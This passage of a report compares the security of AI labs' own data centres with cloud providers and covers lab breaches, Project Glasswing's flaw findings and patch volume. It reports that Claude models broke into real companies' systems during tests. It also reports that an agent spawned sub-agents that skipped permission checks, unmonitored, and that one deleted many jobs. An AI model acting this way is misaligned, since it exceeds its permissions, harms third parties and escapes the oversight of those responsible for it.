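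OpenAI is also replacing part of the hardware. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run its models (OpenAI, 2026). With its own chip, OpenAI could choose security features that it now has to request from NVIDIA, though it has not announced any. Broadcom and the manufacturer Celestica contribute to the hardware, and the chips will go into data centres with "Microsoft and other partners", so people from other companies will still work near them.

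OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" for the data centres it develops with foreign governments. It also promises that nobody will gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, but it would have to enforce that rule in buildings where a partner may employ the guards, and the rule does not stop a technician who opens a server.

Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York in November 2025. It is building them with Fluidstack, another specialist AI cloud.

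| Arrangement | Who operates it | What is public about its security |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's data centres | CoreWeave | Criticism of an older shared service; little about the labs' clusters |
| Stargate in Abilene | Oracle runs the cloud | Oracle's general designs; little about this site |
| Sites with OpenAI's own chips | Microsoft and other partners host them; the division of work is unclear | OpenAI's general promises |
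| Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack | The division of work is unclear | Anthropic's goals of October 2026 for physical and platform security |

Outsiders know less about any of these arrangements than about Azure. A lab may know much more, and it can write its requirements into the design of a new building, which it cannot do with one Amazon finished years ago. This is the strongest reason to expect purpose-built sites to become safer than standard cloud, but neither lab has yet published an independent review of such a site.

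### Where the labs' known failures began

Leaving the clouds would help most if the labs were better at security than their providers. The labs' known failures give some reason to doubt that they are. In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no information about customers.

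In 2026, Anthropic's contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, and The Next Web reports that the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

In three other incidents at Anthropic, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models access to the internet. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar.

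| Failure | Where it began | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | OpenAI's internal messaging system | Not public |
| Key to Mythos Preview, 2026 | A data-collection platform used by Anthropic's vendors | An outside tip |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | An outside company's test environment | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

Anthropic has also missed problems on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there, and the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company discovered them because of the deletion. An agent that had only copied files might have gone unnoticed.

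None of these incidents was a reported failure of a cloud provider. But such a list, like the clean records of AWS and Google, would omit any breach that a provider missed or disclosed only to the lab.

The effect can be large. If k breaches have occurred and each has a chance q of becoming public, the chance that outsiders have heard of none is

P = (1 − q)^k

As an invented example, if three breaches had occurred at providers and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, outsiders would have heard of none of them 73% of the time. If three failures had occurred at the labs and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, outsiders would have heard of none only 12.5% of the time. The list is therefore good evidence that the labs make serious mistakes of their own, but not that they make more than their providers.

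### How Anthropic helps to protect the clouds

The labs can also improve the security of the clouds they depend on. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, an unreleased model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The first partners included AWS, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use of the model.

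The three large cloud providers have published few results about their own systems. AWS ran the model on critical code that it already reviewed continuously with AI, and found "additional opportunities to strengthen our code", but it gave no number. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) reports that an early version of the model did much better than previous models on a test of detecting attacks, but includes no findings about Azure.

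*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first update, reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before. Anthropic did not break the total down by company, because publishing details before customers have installed the fixes would help attackers.

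Its figures for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which the clouds also use, allow a better check. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved the rating. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 deserve it. One flaw, in the encryption software wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have fixed it.

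Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of the serious open-source flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Most of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by November of the same year, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The increase was not due to Mythos Preview alone. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a separate system of more than 100 AI agents, built on several models, that found flaws in Windows, four of them critical. Many of the fixes are for software that customers install themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how much safer Azure has become. Zero Day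 Initiative's *The June 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) questioned whether Microsoft could maintain the quality of so many patches.

Attackers have similar tools. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers found at least one operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Attackers can therefore learn about a flaw from its patch before every customer has installed it. A large cloud provider has to install patches quickly in the hypervisor and the layers below it. A lab that moved its weights to its own data centre would have to do this itself, while the number of patches is growing faster than ever.
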